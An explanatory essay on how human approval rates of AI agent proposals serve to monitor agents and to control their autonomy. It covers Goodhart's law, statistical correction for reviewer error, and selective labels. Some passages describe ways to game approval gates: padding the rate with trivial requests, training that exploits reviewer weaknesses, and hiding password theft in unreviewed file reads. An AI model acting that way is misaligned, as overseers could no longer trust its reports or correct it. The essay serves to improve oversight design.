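# Using human approval rates both to monitor and to control an automated system

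## How one number comes to report on a system and control it

Many automated systems propose actions that a person must accept before anything happens. In software delivery, for example, engineers often release a new version of a program to a small share of users first (a canary release) and watch for trouble before everyone else gets it. An AI agent (software built on a language model that can take actions as well as produce text) can monitor the release. If errors climb or the program slows down, the agent proposes a rollback (a return to the old version), and an engineer approves or rejects it. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) describes such an agent. The paper's sample rollback proposal includes evidence (response times above 200 milliseconds, an error rate up by 3.2%) and a confidence score of 0.91.

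Over some weeks, the engineer's answers produce an approval rate, the share of a system's proposals that a human accepts. The rejection rate is the remaining share. If people also edit proposals, a team can measure a correction rate, the share of proposals that a human had to change.

In reporting use, somebody reads such a number on a dashboard to learn how the system is doing, and nothing follows automatically. If the approval rate drops from 95% to 80%, an engineer looks through the rejected proposals to find out why. Baqar and colleagues use the complement, the human override rate, in this way when they present a rate of 14.3% as a sign that their agents are becoming more trustworthy (their results table gives 12.6% for the same quantity).

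An approval rate begins to control a system when it feeds into a rule, a training reward or a release decision that changes it. The team might decide that once engineers have approved nine rollbacks in ten, the agent may roll back without asking. The team still calculates the rate the same way, but the engineers' decisions now determine how many rollbacks they will get to review in future. In both monitoring and control, the rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality the team actually wants.

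### Three routes to control

The most visible way an approval rate comes to control a system is through an approval gate, a rule that grants or withdraws autonomy when an approval or correction rate crosses a threshold. Such a rule makes sense only if autonomy is adjustable. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that how far an agent acts without its user is a design decision that developers can make separately from what the agent is capable of. They sort agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Somebody then has to decide when it can stop asking, and the team already has a log of past approvals to use as evidence.

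Developers can also use approvals in training, by recording which outputs people accepted and adjusting the model to make similar outputs more likely. The pressure is more continuous than at a gate, because every update moves the model towards what people accepted. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) point out in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that training a deep learning model consists of improving a chosen measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

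*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a worked design for this second route, using agents that learn one professional's working methods. Each decision by that professional becomes a preference pair, a record that one output was better than another. At first the system only looks up these pairs when it produces new drafts, which leaves the underlying model unchanged and is easy to undo. Once enough pairs have accumulated, the operator uses them to retrain the model. A pair based on a human acceptance or correction has a weight of 1.0, while a pair from an automatic comparison had a weight of 0.35 in the pilot. So an acceptance has the same influence on the retrained model whether the professional studied the draft closely or didn't read it.

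The third route is the decision to release or keep a version. A team compares how often people accept the output of the old and new versions, and keeps whichever does better. Over many releases, this selects the versions that people approve most often, even if nobody trains on approvals. Weber and Taneja's design instead uses an automatic quality scorer, not the correction rate, to reject a bad update before it takes effect. The designer chooses each of these connections separately, so approvals can shape a model's training without deciding whether the result ships.

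### A promotion rule, step by step

The gate in *The Digital Apprentice* (June 2026) grants autonomy one skill at a time. An agent starts by only observing. In the sandbox tier, it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews all of them. In the draft tier, its outputs are intended for real use, but a human approves each one before it has any outside effect. In the autonomous tier, it acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a human steps in only for exceptions. Entering the sandbox requires only an observation period and a human's permission. The promotion rule governs the later moves to the draft and autonomous tiers.

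The operator groups the agent's outputs for a skill into consecutive windows of N outputs, with no overlap. The correction rate of a window, written ρ(W), is the number of outputs in it that required a human correction, divided by N. Promotion then depends on the following conditions:

- The correction rate in the current window is lower than it was k windows earlier. Weber and Taneja set k at 3, which they think allows for normal variance while still detecting real improvement.
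- The current correction rate is at or below a ceiling. They give no figure for it.
- If the operator has a validated quality scorer, a program that grades outputs, then at least a set proportion of the outputs in the window must reach a set grade. Without a scorer this condition drops out.
- A human has explicitly authorized the promotion.

Suppose, for illustration, that windows hold 50 outputs and the ceiling is 10%. A reviewer corrects 10 drafts in the first window, then 8, then 5, then 3. The rate has gone from 20% to 6%, so both correction conditions hold, and if there is no scorer the skill needs only a signature. (Read literally, the improvement condition has an odd side effect. If the earlier window contained no corrections, the skill cannot pass, because no rate is lower than zero.)

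The system automatically demotes a skill when its correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when a measure of how unfamiliar the incoming cases are gets too high. To return, the skill must satisfy the whole promotion rule again, with a fresh authorization. Making demotion easier than promotion seems right, because releasing errors into the world is worse than spending some extra time on review. But the correction-rate trigger probably works worst in the autonomous tier, where it matters most, because people review far fewer outputs there and the rate doesn't include errors that nobody sees. Protection then has to come from the unfamiliarity measure and automatic quality checks.

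Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can indicate "either genuine competence or a reviewer who has stopped ..." The invented figures above would be the same if the agent never improved and produced 10 faulty drafts in every window, while the reviewer caught 10 of them, then 8, then 5, then 3. The skill would still go up a tier. The improvement condition makes this worse, because habituation, the decline in a reviewer's attention as similar requests repeat, produces the downward slope that the rule requires.

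The scorer could break the tie if its grades don't derive from the reviewer's approvals. But one of the scorers Weber and Taneja list for ranking drafts measures how close a draft comes to examples a human has already approved. The human authorization is a weaker safeguard if the person who signs has little evidence besides the same correction rate.

Their own remedy is to monitor the reviewer's engagement, and they recommend periodic seeded checks, which place proposals known to be bad harmlessly among real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them. But the promotion formula has no term for engagement, so a team could implement the formula exactly and leave the checks out.

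### The simpler rule

Baqar and colleagues propose a gate with fewer parts. Their agents move through four "trust tiers". In the first, an agent only makes recommendations. In the second, a human must approve every action. In the third, the agent acts alone within narrow bounds, for instance by rolling back a canary release that carries at most 20% of traffic. In the fourth, it acts with full autonomy, subject to a kill switch and continuous audit. An agent enters the second tier after 85% accuracy over 30 decisions, and the fourth after a 95% success rate over 100 deployments with no policy violations. To enter the third, where it first acts without asking permission, it needs "90% approval alignment over 50 actions."

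Baqar and colleagues never define approval alignment. It most naturally means that humans approved at least 45 of the agent's 50 proposals. It could also mean that the agent's choice matched one that a human had made independently. That would be a much stronger test, because a person who commits to an answer before seeing the proposal can't simply approve it without thinking. Baqar and colleagues say that expert review and automated testing validate each transition, but they don't explain how. On the first reading, the rule has the same blind spot as the correction rate, and it has no trend condition or scorer. It also counts every rejection equally, whether the rejected action would have wasted ten minutes or interrupted all of the roughly 5,000 sessions their example service handles at once.

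Both rules are proposals, and neither is evidence that organizations commonly run such gates. Baqar and colleagues promoted the agents in their case study on a fixed schedule (two weeks in the bottom tier, two in the next, four in the third), and they describe the results as production-like but anonymized or simulated. Weber and Taneja ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, in which one language model graded another's drafts. The average grade rose from 0.717 to 0.957 once the system had material on the professional's methods. This is some evidence about the quality of the drafts, though only as graded by a model. Weber and Taneja report no correction rates or promotions from the pilot, so the gate itself remains untested.

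### Goodhart's law

Economists ran into a similar difficulty with the money supply. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for a more manageable target and settled on monetary aggregates, which are variously defined totals of the money in an economy. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down.

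Charles Goodhart, for many years an adviser at the Bank of England, describes the breakdown in a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). He concedes that the oil shock and volatile interest rates of 1973–74 could explain part of it, but he was struck that the damage seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the meeting, lists two papers by him in the conference volumes of 1976.

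Goodhart calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, later offered some support by citing a comparison of developed economies in which each country's targeted aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones.

Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure." A year later, in an article about the inspection of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern reworded it into the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her article, *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), also contains the phrase "audit does more than monitor," which suits approval rates rather better.

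The 1975 wording is more exact for approval rates, first because it identifies what can fail. An approval rate of 96% still accurately measures how often people clicked "approve", whatever rule depends on it, but high approval may no longer go along with good proposals. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2019) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimization, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four ways it can happen. Even a partial weakening of that relationship is enough to mislead whoever relies on the gate.

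"Control purposes" is also broader than "target", which suggests that somebody is trying to hit it. A gate can go wrong even if neither the agent nor the reviewer is trying to raise the approval rate, because the gate selects for few corrections whatever the cause. Goodhart also noticed that the people in charge can help distort a measure. Authorities that have set a target, he writes, often want to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation by those they regulate. A team that has promised its managers an autonomous agent by spring has much the same incentive.

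Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains why a real regularity can still fail under control. Sales of wedding rings in April may well predict weddings in June. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. The correlation was real, but it depended on the conditions when the data were collected. The link between approvals and quality depends on conditions in the same way. If a team finds that approvals track quality while engineers read every proposal and nothing depends on the result, that finding applies to those conditions, and using approvals as a gate changes them.

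Targeting a measure does not always ruin it. The writer Dan Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, observes that a thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which remains a good measure throughout. He advises targeting the thing one cares about instead of something related to it. By that standard, an approval rate is a good target where a person's acceptance is nearly the goal, as with an agent that picks background music for one listener. It is a much weaker target for rollbacks, because the engineer can be wrong.

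Davies's other example is the number of smallpox cases, which is a good measure of progress against the disease even when an eradication program targets that number. A reader commenting on his later post, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* (2026), objects that only detected or reported cases can be counted, and that a program could cut the detected number by testing less. Corrections are likewise only the errors a reviewer detects, and a reviewer who checks less will find fewer of them.

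## What an approval rate can and cannot reveal

Reviewers approve some bad proposals from an agent and reject some good ones, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't mean that 97% of the proposals were good. In the same way, a screening test for a disease misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share of positive results differs from the share of people who are sick. The gap between the approval rate and the share of good proposals exists even when the rate is only reported and no rule or training process depends on it.

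Three quantities determine the approval rate. The bad-action share, q, is the fraction of proposals that a careful, informed reviewer would reject. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the actual reviewer rejects a bad proposal. The false-rejection rate, r, is the probability that the actual reviewer rejects a good one.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are bad, so q is 10%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 60% rejects 60 of the bad ones. If the same reviewer also rejects 2% of the good proposals, that adds 18 rejections out of 900. The total is 78 rejections, and the approval rate is 92.2%. For any values of the three quantities, the expected approval rate A is:

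A = 1 − qd − (1 − q)r

The term qd is the share of all proposals that are bad and rejected (60 in 1,000 here), and (1 − q)r is the share that are good and rejected (18 in 1,000). All other proposals count as approved, including the 40 bad ones the reviewer missed.

### One rate, many bad-action shares

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission prompts, which are requests to take a particular step such as running a command. Assume for the moment that these users never reject a good command, so r is 0. The formula shrinks to A = 1 − qd, and qd must equal 3%. If users catch every bad command, then 3% of commands are bad. If they catch half, 6% are bad. If they catch 13.6%, about 22% are bad. (The 13.6% is the share of paid testers who rejected a planted dangerous command in an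 experiment that Anthropic describes in the same post.)

False rejections, by contrast, lower the estimated share of bad commands, because some of the rejected 3% were good. Each cell below gives the share of bad commands that would produce an approval rate of exactly 97%.

| Detection rate (d) | r = 0% | r = 1% | r = 2% | r = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
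| 13.6% | 22% | 16% | 9% | 0% |
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 0% |

A 97% approval rate could come from an agent that never proposes anything bad or from one that does so most of the time. It does rule out some combinations of d, the share of bad proposals the reviewer rejects, and r, the share of good proposals the reviewer rejects. The 3% rejection rate is a weighted average of d and r, so it has to lie between them, and a reviewer who catches at least half of bad proposals can't be wrongly rejecting more than 3% of good ones. But the approval rate alone leaves q, the share of proposals that are bad, almost entirely open.

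Every q in the table is hypothetical, and 22% is not an estimate of how often Claude Code proposes something bad. The detection rate used to calculate it comes from one experiment in a test environment, with one clearly dangerous command per session. Developers guarding their own files might notice more, but they might also miss subtler mistakes more often than the testers missed a blatant one. The 97% describes ordinary users at work, so the calculation combines two different groups of people.

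On its own, a 97% approval rate is weak evidence that many users are clicking reflexively. Anthropic argues that a rate this high suggests they are, and it may well be right, but perfectly attentive users would also approve 97% of prompts if 3% of the commands were bad. Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The experiment is much better evidence, because the people running it knew which command was dangerous.

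The formula also shows that an agent can meet a fixed approval threshold even when most of its actions are bad. One example is a gate that requires 90% approval, like the one Baqar and colleagues propose for letting an agent act without asking. With r at 0 and d at 13.6%, expected approval stays at or above 90% until about 73% of the agent's actions are bad. If every action were bad, the reviewer would still approve 86.4% of them on average. The agent would then have about a 31% chance of getting at least 45 approvals in a window of 50 decisions, if each decision is independent.

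### Working backwards from the rejection rate

If a team knows d and r, it can run the calculation in reverse. Let R be the rejection rate, 1 − A. Then R = qd + (1 − q)r, which rearranges to R = r + q(d − r), and so:

q = (R − r) / (d − r)

In the example with 1,000 proposals, R was 7.8%, d was 60% and r was 2%. The formula gives 5.8 divided by 58, or 10%, which is the share of bad proposals the example started with.

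The formula comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is, and showed how to correct it. Epidemiologists call d the sensitivity of a test and 1 − r its specificity. The denominator, d − r, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a standard measure of test quality called Youden's index. Researchers now apply the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers, as in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

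The correction works worst for the reviewers who need it most. If d equals r, the reviewer is as likely to reject a good proposal as a bad one, the denominator is zero, and R stays the same whatever the agent does. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests at random will produce a 97% approval rate however good or bad the agent is.

Close to that point, the formula still gives an answer, but small errors in the inputs become large errors in q. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the estimate, when d and r are known exactly, as R(1 − R) / n(d − r)², where n is the number of cases. Suppose a team has 1,000 decisions and a rejection rate of 3%. For a perfect reviewer, the standard error of q (its typical chance error) is about half a percentage point. With d at 13.6% and r at 0, the standard error rises to 4 points.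 If d exceeds r by only 2 points, it rises to 27 points, which makes the estimate useless.

In practice d and r are also estimates, usually from a smaller sample. Edwards and colleagues work through a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave 1 false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If one more of those 32 people had tested positive, the corrected prevalence would have been below zero.

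A public dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic was about the same problem. Researchers in Santa Clara County, California, tested 3,330 residents for antibodies and found 50 positives, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, far more than the official case count. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* and pointed out that the number of positives alone cannot determine three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity). In the trials used to check the test, 2 of 401 known negatives had tested positive. The false-positive rate was therefore uncertain enough that the data fit any prevalence from 0% to about 2%.

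The next analysis used a larger set of validation studies and let the test's accuracy vary between them. The upper limit rose to 16%, because only three studies had measured sensitivity, too few for the model to rule out a test that missed most infections. Bringing the limit back down to 2.1% required assuming that sensitivity varies little between studies.

Which of the two error rates matters more depends on the reviewer. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) found that sensitivity did not affect the Santa Clara result as long as it stayed between 80% and 95%, while lowering the false-positive rate by one point raised the estimated prevalence by about 1.3 points. Estimating q from human approval of routine requests is probably harder, because both error rates matter. With a rejection rate of 3% and a detection rate of 13.6%, one extra point of false rejections lowers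 the estimate of q by six points, and an error in the detection rate also changes the estimate a great deal.

### Error rates that do not travel

A team might measure d and r once, carefully, and use those values from then on. This works only if the error rates stay the same in new settings, and there is good evidence that they often don't.

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Alarms to Probabilities*, applied the correction to a human inspector in a compressor factory. They gave the inspector recordings of faulty and sound machines from the hardest part of the range. Excluding recordings the inspector called undecidable, the inspector flagged 19 of 21 faulty machines (d was about 90%) and 11 of 19 sound ones (r was about 58%). The inspector was too suspicious, so a raw rejection rate would have made the machines look worse than they were.

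The inspector also checked a sample of machines that had raised no alarm and judged 13.3% of them faulty. If r were also 58% for those machines, the formula would give an impossible negative prevalence, so the inspector must have made far fewer false rejections on these easier cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues therefore corrected each group of machines separately and estimated the real fault rate in the no-alarm group at 4% to 10%. The error rate of an engineer reviewing rollbacks probably also differs between obvious outages and borderline slowdowns.

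Error rates can also change with the system under review. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), language models graded the answers that two other models gave to exam-style questions. In biology, one grader had a Youden's index of 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. A correction that applied the error rates from one model's biology answers to both models ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence.

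The same thing could easily happen when a team compares two versions of an agent by approval rate. Say that 10% of the old version's proposals are bad and reviewers catch half of them, for an approval rate of 95%. The new version makes twice as many bad proposals, but it explains them more fluently and reviewers catch only a fifth. Its approval rate is 96%. The team would keep the new version, which would still look better if they corrected both figures with the old detection rate.

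The interface also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Half of the proposals were unsafe. The researchers varied only how much information the approval prompt showed and how it was organized, with 20 people using each version.

| Approval prompt | d | r | Overall approval rate |
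|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 73% |
| Exact details of the action added | 57% | 10% | 67% |
| User's original instructions and full event log added | 68% | 13% | 60% |
| Same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 55% |

The mix of proposals never changed, yet the approval rate fell from 73% to 55%. The worst prompt produced the highest rate, because people using it approved more of everything, and above all more of the unsafe proposals. Somebody who saw only the approval rates might conclude that the agent behaved best when reviewers had the least information. (The ordering of the two most detailed prompts is less certain, since the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be due to chance.)

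Part of the difference comes from information that a short prompt leaves out. In one of the study's scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless. But the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user had said not to send, and a reviewer could not discover this from a one-line description, however carefully they read it.

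### Short windows

Even if d and r are stable, a rate based on a few dozen decisions is a rough estimate. An engineer's approval of 50 proposals in a row doesn't show that the rejection rate is near zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned surgeons against the same inference from a run of operations without complications. Their rule is that if an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n, or 6% for 50 cases.

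If the true rejection rate is p, the chance of seeing no rejections in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 50 decisions, this chance is 5% when p is about 5.8%. At any lower rejection rate, 50 approvals in a row would occur more than 5% of the time, so observing them isn't enough to rule out that rate.

The 6% is only an upper limit on the reviewer's rejection rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to summarizing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking two things when a trial reports no adverse events: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. Both questions apply to approvals. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions and never rejects a good one, a 6% rejection rate corresponds to 44% of actions being bad. So 50 straight approvals from this reviewer are compatible with an agent that is wrong almost half the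 time. To lower the upper limit on bad actions to 1%, the team would need about 2,200 straight approvals from this reviewer, compared with 300 from a perfect one.

The estimate is no more precise when a window contains rejections. If an engineer approves 45 of 50 proposals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rejection rate runs from about 3% to 22%. An agent with a long-run approval rate of 85% would pass a gate requiring at least 45 approvals out of 50 about 22% of the time.

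Comparing two short windows is less reliable than reading one, because both contain noise. The improvement condition in Weber and Taneja's promotion rule compares windows three apart, but the gap doesn't reduce the noise in either window. If each window has 50 outputs and the underlying correction rate stays at 10%, the later window will show an improvement about 43% of the time. A skill that is evaluated repeatedly will therefore soon meet the improvement condition by luck, although the rule's ceiling on corrections and its other conditions still apply.

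These figures assume that decisions are independent, which makes the data seem more informative than they are. If one engineer gave 50 approvals on one quiet afternoon, all for the same kind of request, those approvals would provide much less information than 50 from different people in different circumstances.

### What an average leaves out

Because an approval rate counts every decision equally, frequent harmless requests can hide rare dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 980 requests to read a file and 20 to delete a database table. The engineer approves all of the reads and half of the deletions. The overall approval rate is 99%, while the rate for deletions is 50%. A gate based on the overall rate would let the agent delete tables unsupervised, which it shouldn't do when half of its deletion requests were rejected.

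Thomas and Uminsky note that designers of performance measures for machine-learning systems must choose how heavily to penalize frequent medium-sized mistakes relative to rare large ones. With a plain approval rate, every mistake counts the same by default, whatever its size.

The mix of requests also affects the overall approval rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the agent's plans. If plans made up a tenth of the requests, the combined rejection rate would be 6.6%. If they made up a fifth, it would be 10.2%, even if the quality of plans and commands stayed the same. To tell whether an agent is improving, a team therefore has to compare similar requests, at least by separating them by type and potential damage. This leaves fewer decisions in each category, and usually the fewest in the dangerous ones.

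### What people mean when they approve

A reviewer may approve a bad proposal because they missed a problem, but people also click "approve" for other reasons, and a log records all these approvals in the same way.

An approval can mean that the reviewer checked the proposal and thinks it is correct, or only that the reviewer finds it tolerable. For example, an engineer might accept a rollback that affects slightly more users than necessary. Whether that rollback counts as a bad proposal depends on the standard, and two careful reviewers could disagree. A team that wants to measure q has to settle the standard first, or its result will depend on whom it asks.

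Reviewers sometimes approve proposals without reading them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracked code review at one company over time. The share of pull requests (code changes submitted for review before being merged into the main program) on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%, so silent approvals made up a growing part of human review. Some of them surely followed a careful reading of a change that needed no comment, but an approval log records these the same way as approvals from reviewers who only glanced at the title.

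A reviewer may also approve a flawed proposal because accepting it takes less effort than fixing it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took about 16 seconds with the barest prompt and 39 seconds with the full event log. For somebody who handles 100 requests a day, the difference is about 37 minutes. Writing a correction takes longer still. A reviewer who notices a small error might reasonably let it through if the correction would take ten minutes and somebody else will have to deal with the error. Training people to spot more errors wouldn't change this outcome, because the reviewer already noticed the error.

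Rejections are ambiguous too. An engineer may reject a sensible rollback because a colleague is about to fix the fault, or reject a plan because reading it prompted a better idea. The 39% of Claude Code plans that users rejected were not necessarily bad.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats the rejection rate as one piece of evidence about whether human approval works, along with how long reviewers take, how often they edit proposals, what the screen shows them, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. If approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its configuration allows. The additional measures can't establish what each approval meant, but a median decision time of two seconds on 400-line changes makes it hard to believe that reviewers checked the changes and found them correct.

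### When the rate is informative

An approval rate is useful when the detection rate is high, stable and measured.

A high detection rate makes the approval rate more sensitive to changes in quality. If q rises by 10 percentage points, A falls by 10 points multiplied by (d − r). With a perfect reviewer, an approval rate of 97% would drop to 87%, and a team could distinguish that from chance with roughly 55 decisions before the change and 55 after. With d at 13.6% and r at 0, the rate would drop from 97% to only about 95.6%, and the team would need around 1,500 decisions before and 1,500 after.

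As with Weber and Taneja's correction rate, less careful reviewing produces the same numbers as a better agent. A sudden fall in the approval rate always deserves investigation, but a team can attribute it to the agent only if the reviewers, the prompts and the types of request have stayed much the same.

Measuring reviewers' detection rate matters because people can otherwise assume whatever rate suits them. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 deployment policies for AI agents, each of which sent some cases to human reviewers. When the assumed success rate of human review was 80%, 318 of the policies met their reliability target. Raising the assumed rate to 85% increased that number to 472, although the agents' recorded performance was the same in both calculations.

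A team can sometimes tell that its reviewers' detection rate is poor without measuring it directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how often people override a machine with the machine's measured error rate, on the grounds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. The rejection rate R is at least qd, where q is the share of proposals that are bad and d is the detection rate, so d can't be higher than R/q. If an independent check finds that 8% of an agent's proposals are bad while reviewers reject 1%, they are catching at most one bad proposal in eight.

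The most practical use of the approval rate is to set an upper limit on the bad-action share. By the same inequality, that share can't be higher than R/d, whatever the false-rejection rate. If tests show that reviewers catch at least 85% of bad proposals, and they reject 3% over a large number of decisions, then at most about 3.5% of the proposals are bad. The team only needs a minimum value of d that it can trust for the same kind of request and the same working conditions. If the reviewers later become less careful and catch only 30% of bad proposals, the same 3% rejection rate allows a bad-action share of up to 10%, and the approval log won't show the difference.

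## Why using the number for control changes what it means

An approval gate can change which requests reach reviewers, and how carefully reviewers work, even if the agent stays exactly the same.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals in a month. 900 are routine, such as reading a file, and reviewers approve 99% of them. The other 100 are risky, such as changing a live database, and reviewers approve 80% of those. The overall approval rate is 97.1% (891 plus 80 approvals out of 1,000). The team has decided to give the agent more autonomy whenever the rate is above 95%, so it lets routine actions run without review.

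The next month, the agent makes 1,000 proposals of the same kinds and quality. A person reviews only the 100 risky ones, and the measured approval rate is 80%. If the software logs every unreviewed action as an approval, the rate is 98% instead.

Either figure can cause the gate to make the wrong decision. If the gate demotes agents that fall below 90%, the 80% rate puts routine actions back under review. The rate then returns to 97.1% and the gate promotes the agent again, so the agent could keep alternating between tiers without changing its behavior. If automatic approvals count, the gate can't demote the agent at all, because 900 automatic approvals keep the rate at 90% even when reviewers reject every risky proposal. The rate rises from 97.1% to 98% only because nine routine actions a month that reviewers used to reject now go ahead.

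Separate rates for routine and risky actions would prevent this confusion, since the risky rate is 80% in both months. But the team no longer has a current rate for routine actions, only last month's 99%, so it can't tell if that rate changes.

### Judgements that nobody makes

Statisticians call this difficulty the selective labels problem, and Lakkaraju and colleagues analysed it under that name in 2017. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core of the problem as having to evaluate a decision system with data from the same system that people want to improve. Bail is a standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while on bail only if the judge grants it.

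If a reviewer at an approval gate rejects a rollback, nobody finds out whether it would have helped. If the gate lets a rollback through unreviewed, the team may see the result but has no human judgement of the proposal. Only proposals that a person reviewed and approved can supply both a judgement and a result. The team can't safely assume that the unreviewed actions resemble the reviewed ones, because the gate separated them based on differences between them.

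If a log fills the gap by counting unreviewed actions as approvals, it hides any mistakes among them and looks more certain as people check less. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tested a similar shortcut for estimating dollar totals from administrative texts. Texts that met an acceptance rule kept their machine-assigned labels, and people read cases from the remainder. Mistakes among the accepted texts therefore affected the total, and reading more of the remainder couldn't reveal them. With an error allowance of 10%, the rule accepted every text in 3 of 30 test runs. The estimate then had an uncertainty interval of zero width, which was correct only if the machine's errors canceled out.

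The gate may also change how well people review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that by the three-hundredth routine request the person is tired and primed to click "approve". In its demonstration, safety was highest when the system sent only some of the actions to a human. Removing 900 routine requests could therefore help reviewers judge the remaining 100 risky ones. Suppose 30 of those are bad, and reviewers used to catch 20 but now catch 25. The approval rate for risky actions falls from 80% to 75% because oversight has improved, but under the gate the lower rate would count against the agent.

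### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but have different causes and need different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A team that picks whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure is partly selecting for luck. For example, a team might test 20 versions of an agent on 50 decisions each and keep the one with the highest approval rate. If every version has a long-run approval rate of 90%, the winner will average about 97% in the test but 90% in use. Longer tests shrink this gap, but some of it remains as long as the measure is inexact.

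Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal breaks down. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Similarly, the highest approval rates may come mostly from reviewers who don't read the proposals. Suppose 100 teams each review 100 proposals from their own agent. Ninety-five teams review carefully and approve 90% on average, while the other five approve everything without reading it. A threshold of 85% lets through nearly all the agents. Raising it to 99% out of caution would select the five worst-supervised agents and only rarely any others (the expected number from the 95 careful teams is 0.03).

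Causal Goodhart occurs when the people in charge do something that changes how the measure relates to the goal. For example, a team might shorten its approval prompts just to save reviewers' time. If reviewers reacted like the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the approval rate would jump, and the gate might promote an agent that had not improved. Letting routine actions skip review is also a causal effect, because the team's decision changes which proposals count toward the rate.

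Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims. The best-known variety, the cobra effect, is named after a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect the reward. A company could create the same incentive by promising a software supplier a bonus if its agent reaches 95% approval. If reviewers currently approve 60 of 80 proposals, or 75%, the supplier can make the agent ask permission for another 320 trivial steps. Reviewers approve all of these, and the rate rises to 380 out of 400, or 95%. In other cases, the other party has a motive before the gate exists. For example, an attacker who learns that file reads skip review can hide the theft of passwords in a file read.

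Of the four mechanisms, only the adversarial one needs a strategic agent. A team could have an honest supplier, conscientious reviewers and an agent with no information about the gate, and still promote the wrong version because of luck or a shorter prompt. Removing incentives to cheat is worthwhile, but it leaves the other three mechanisms in place. Training on approvals blurs the distinction somewhat, because it can produce an agent that exploits reviewers' weaknesses even though neither the agent nor anyone else planned it.

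### Friedman's thermostat

Control that works well can also remove the information from a measure, even when nobody makes a mistake. The usual illustration comes from the economist Milton Friedman. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compared American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and later inflation to the temperature of the same room with a fairly good one. Friedman used the image to praise the Federal Reserve's improved performance.

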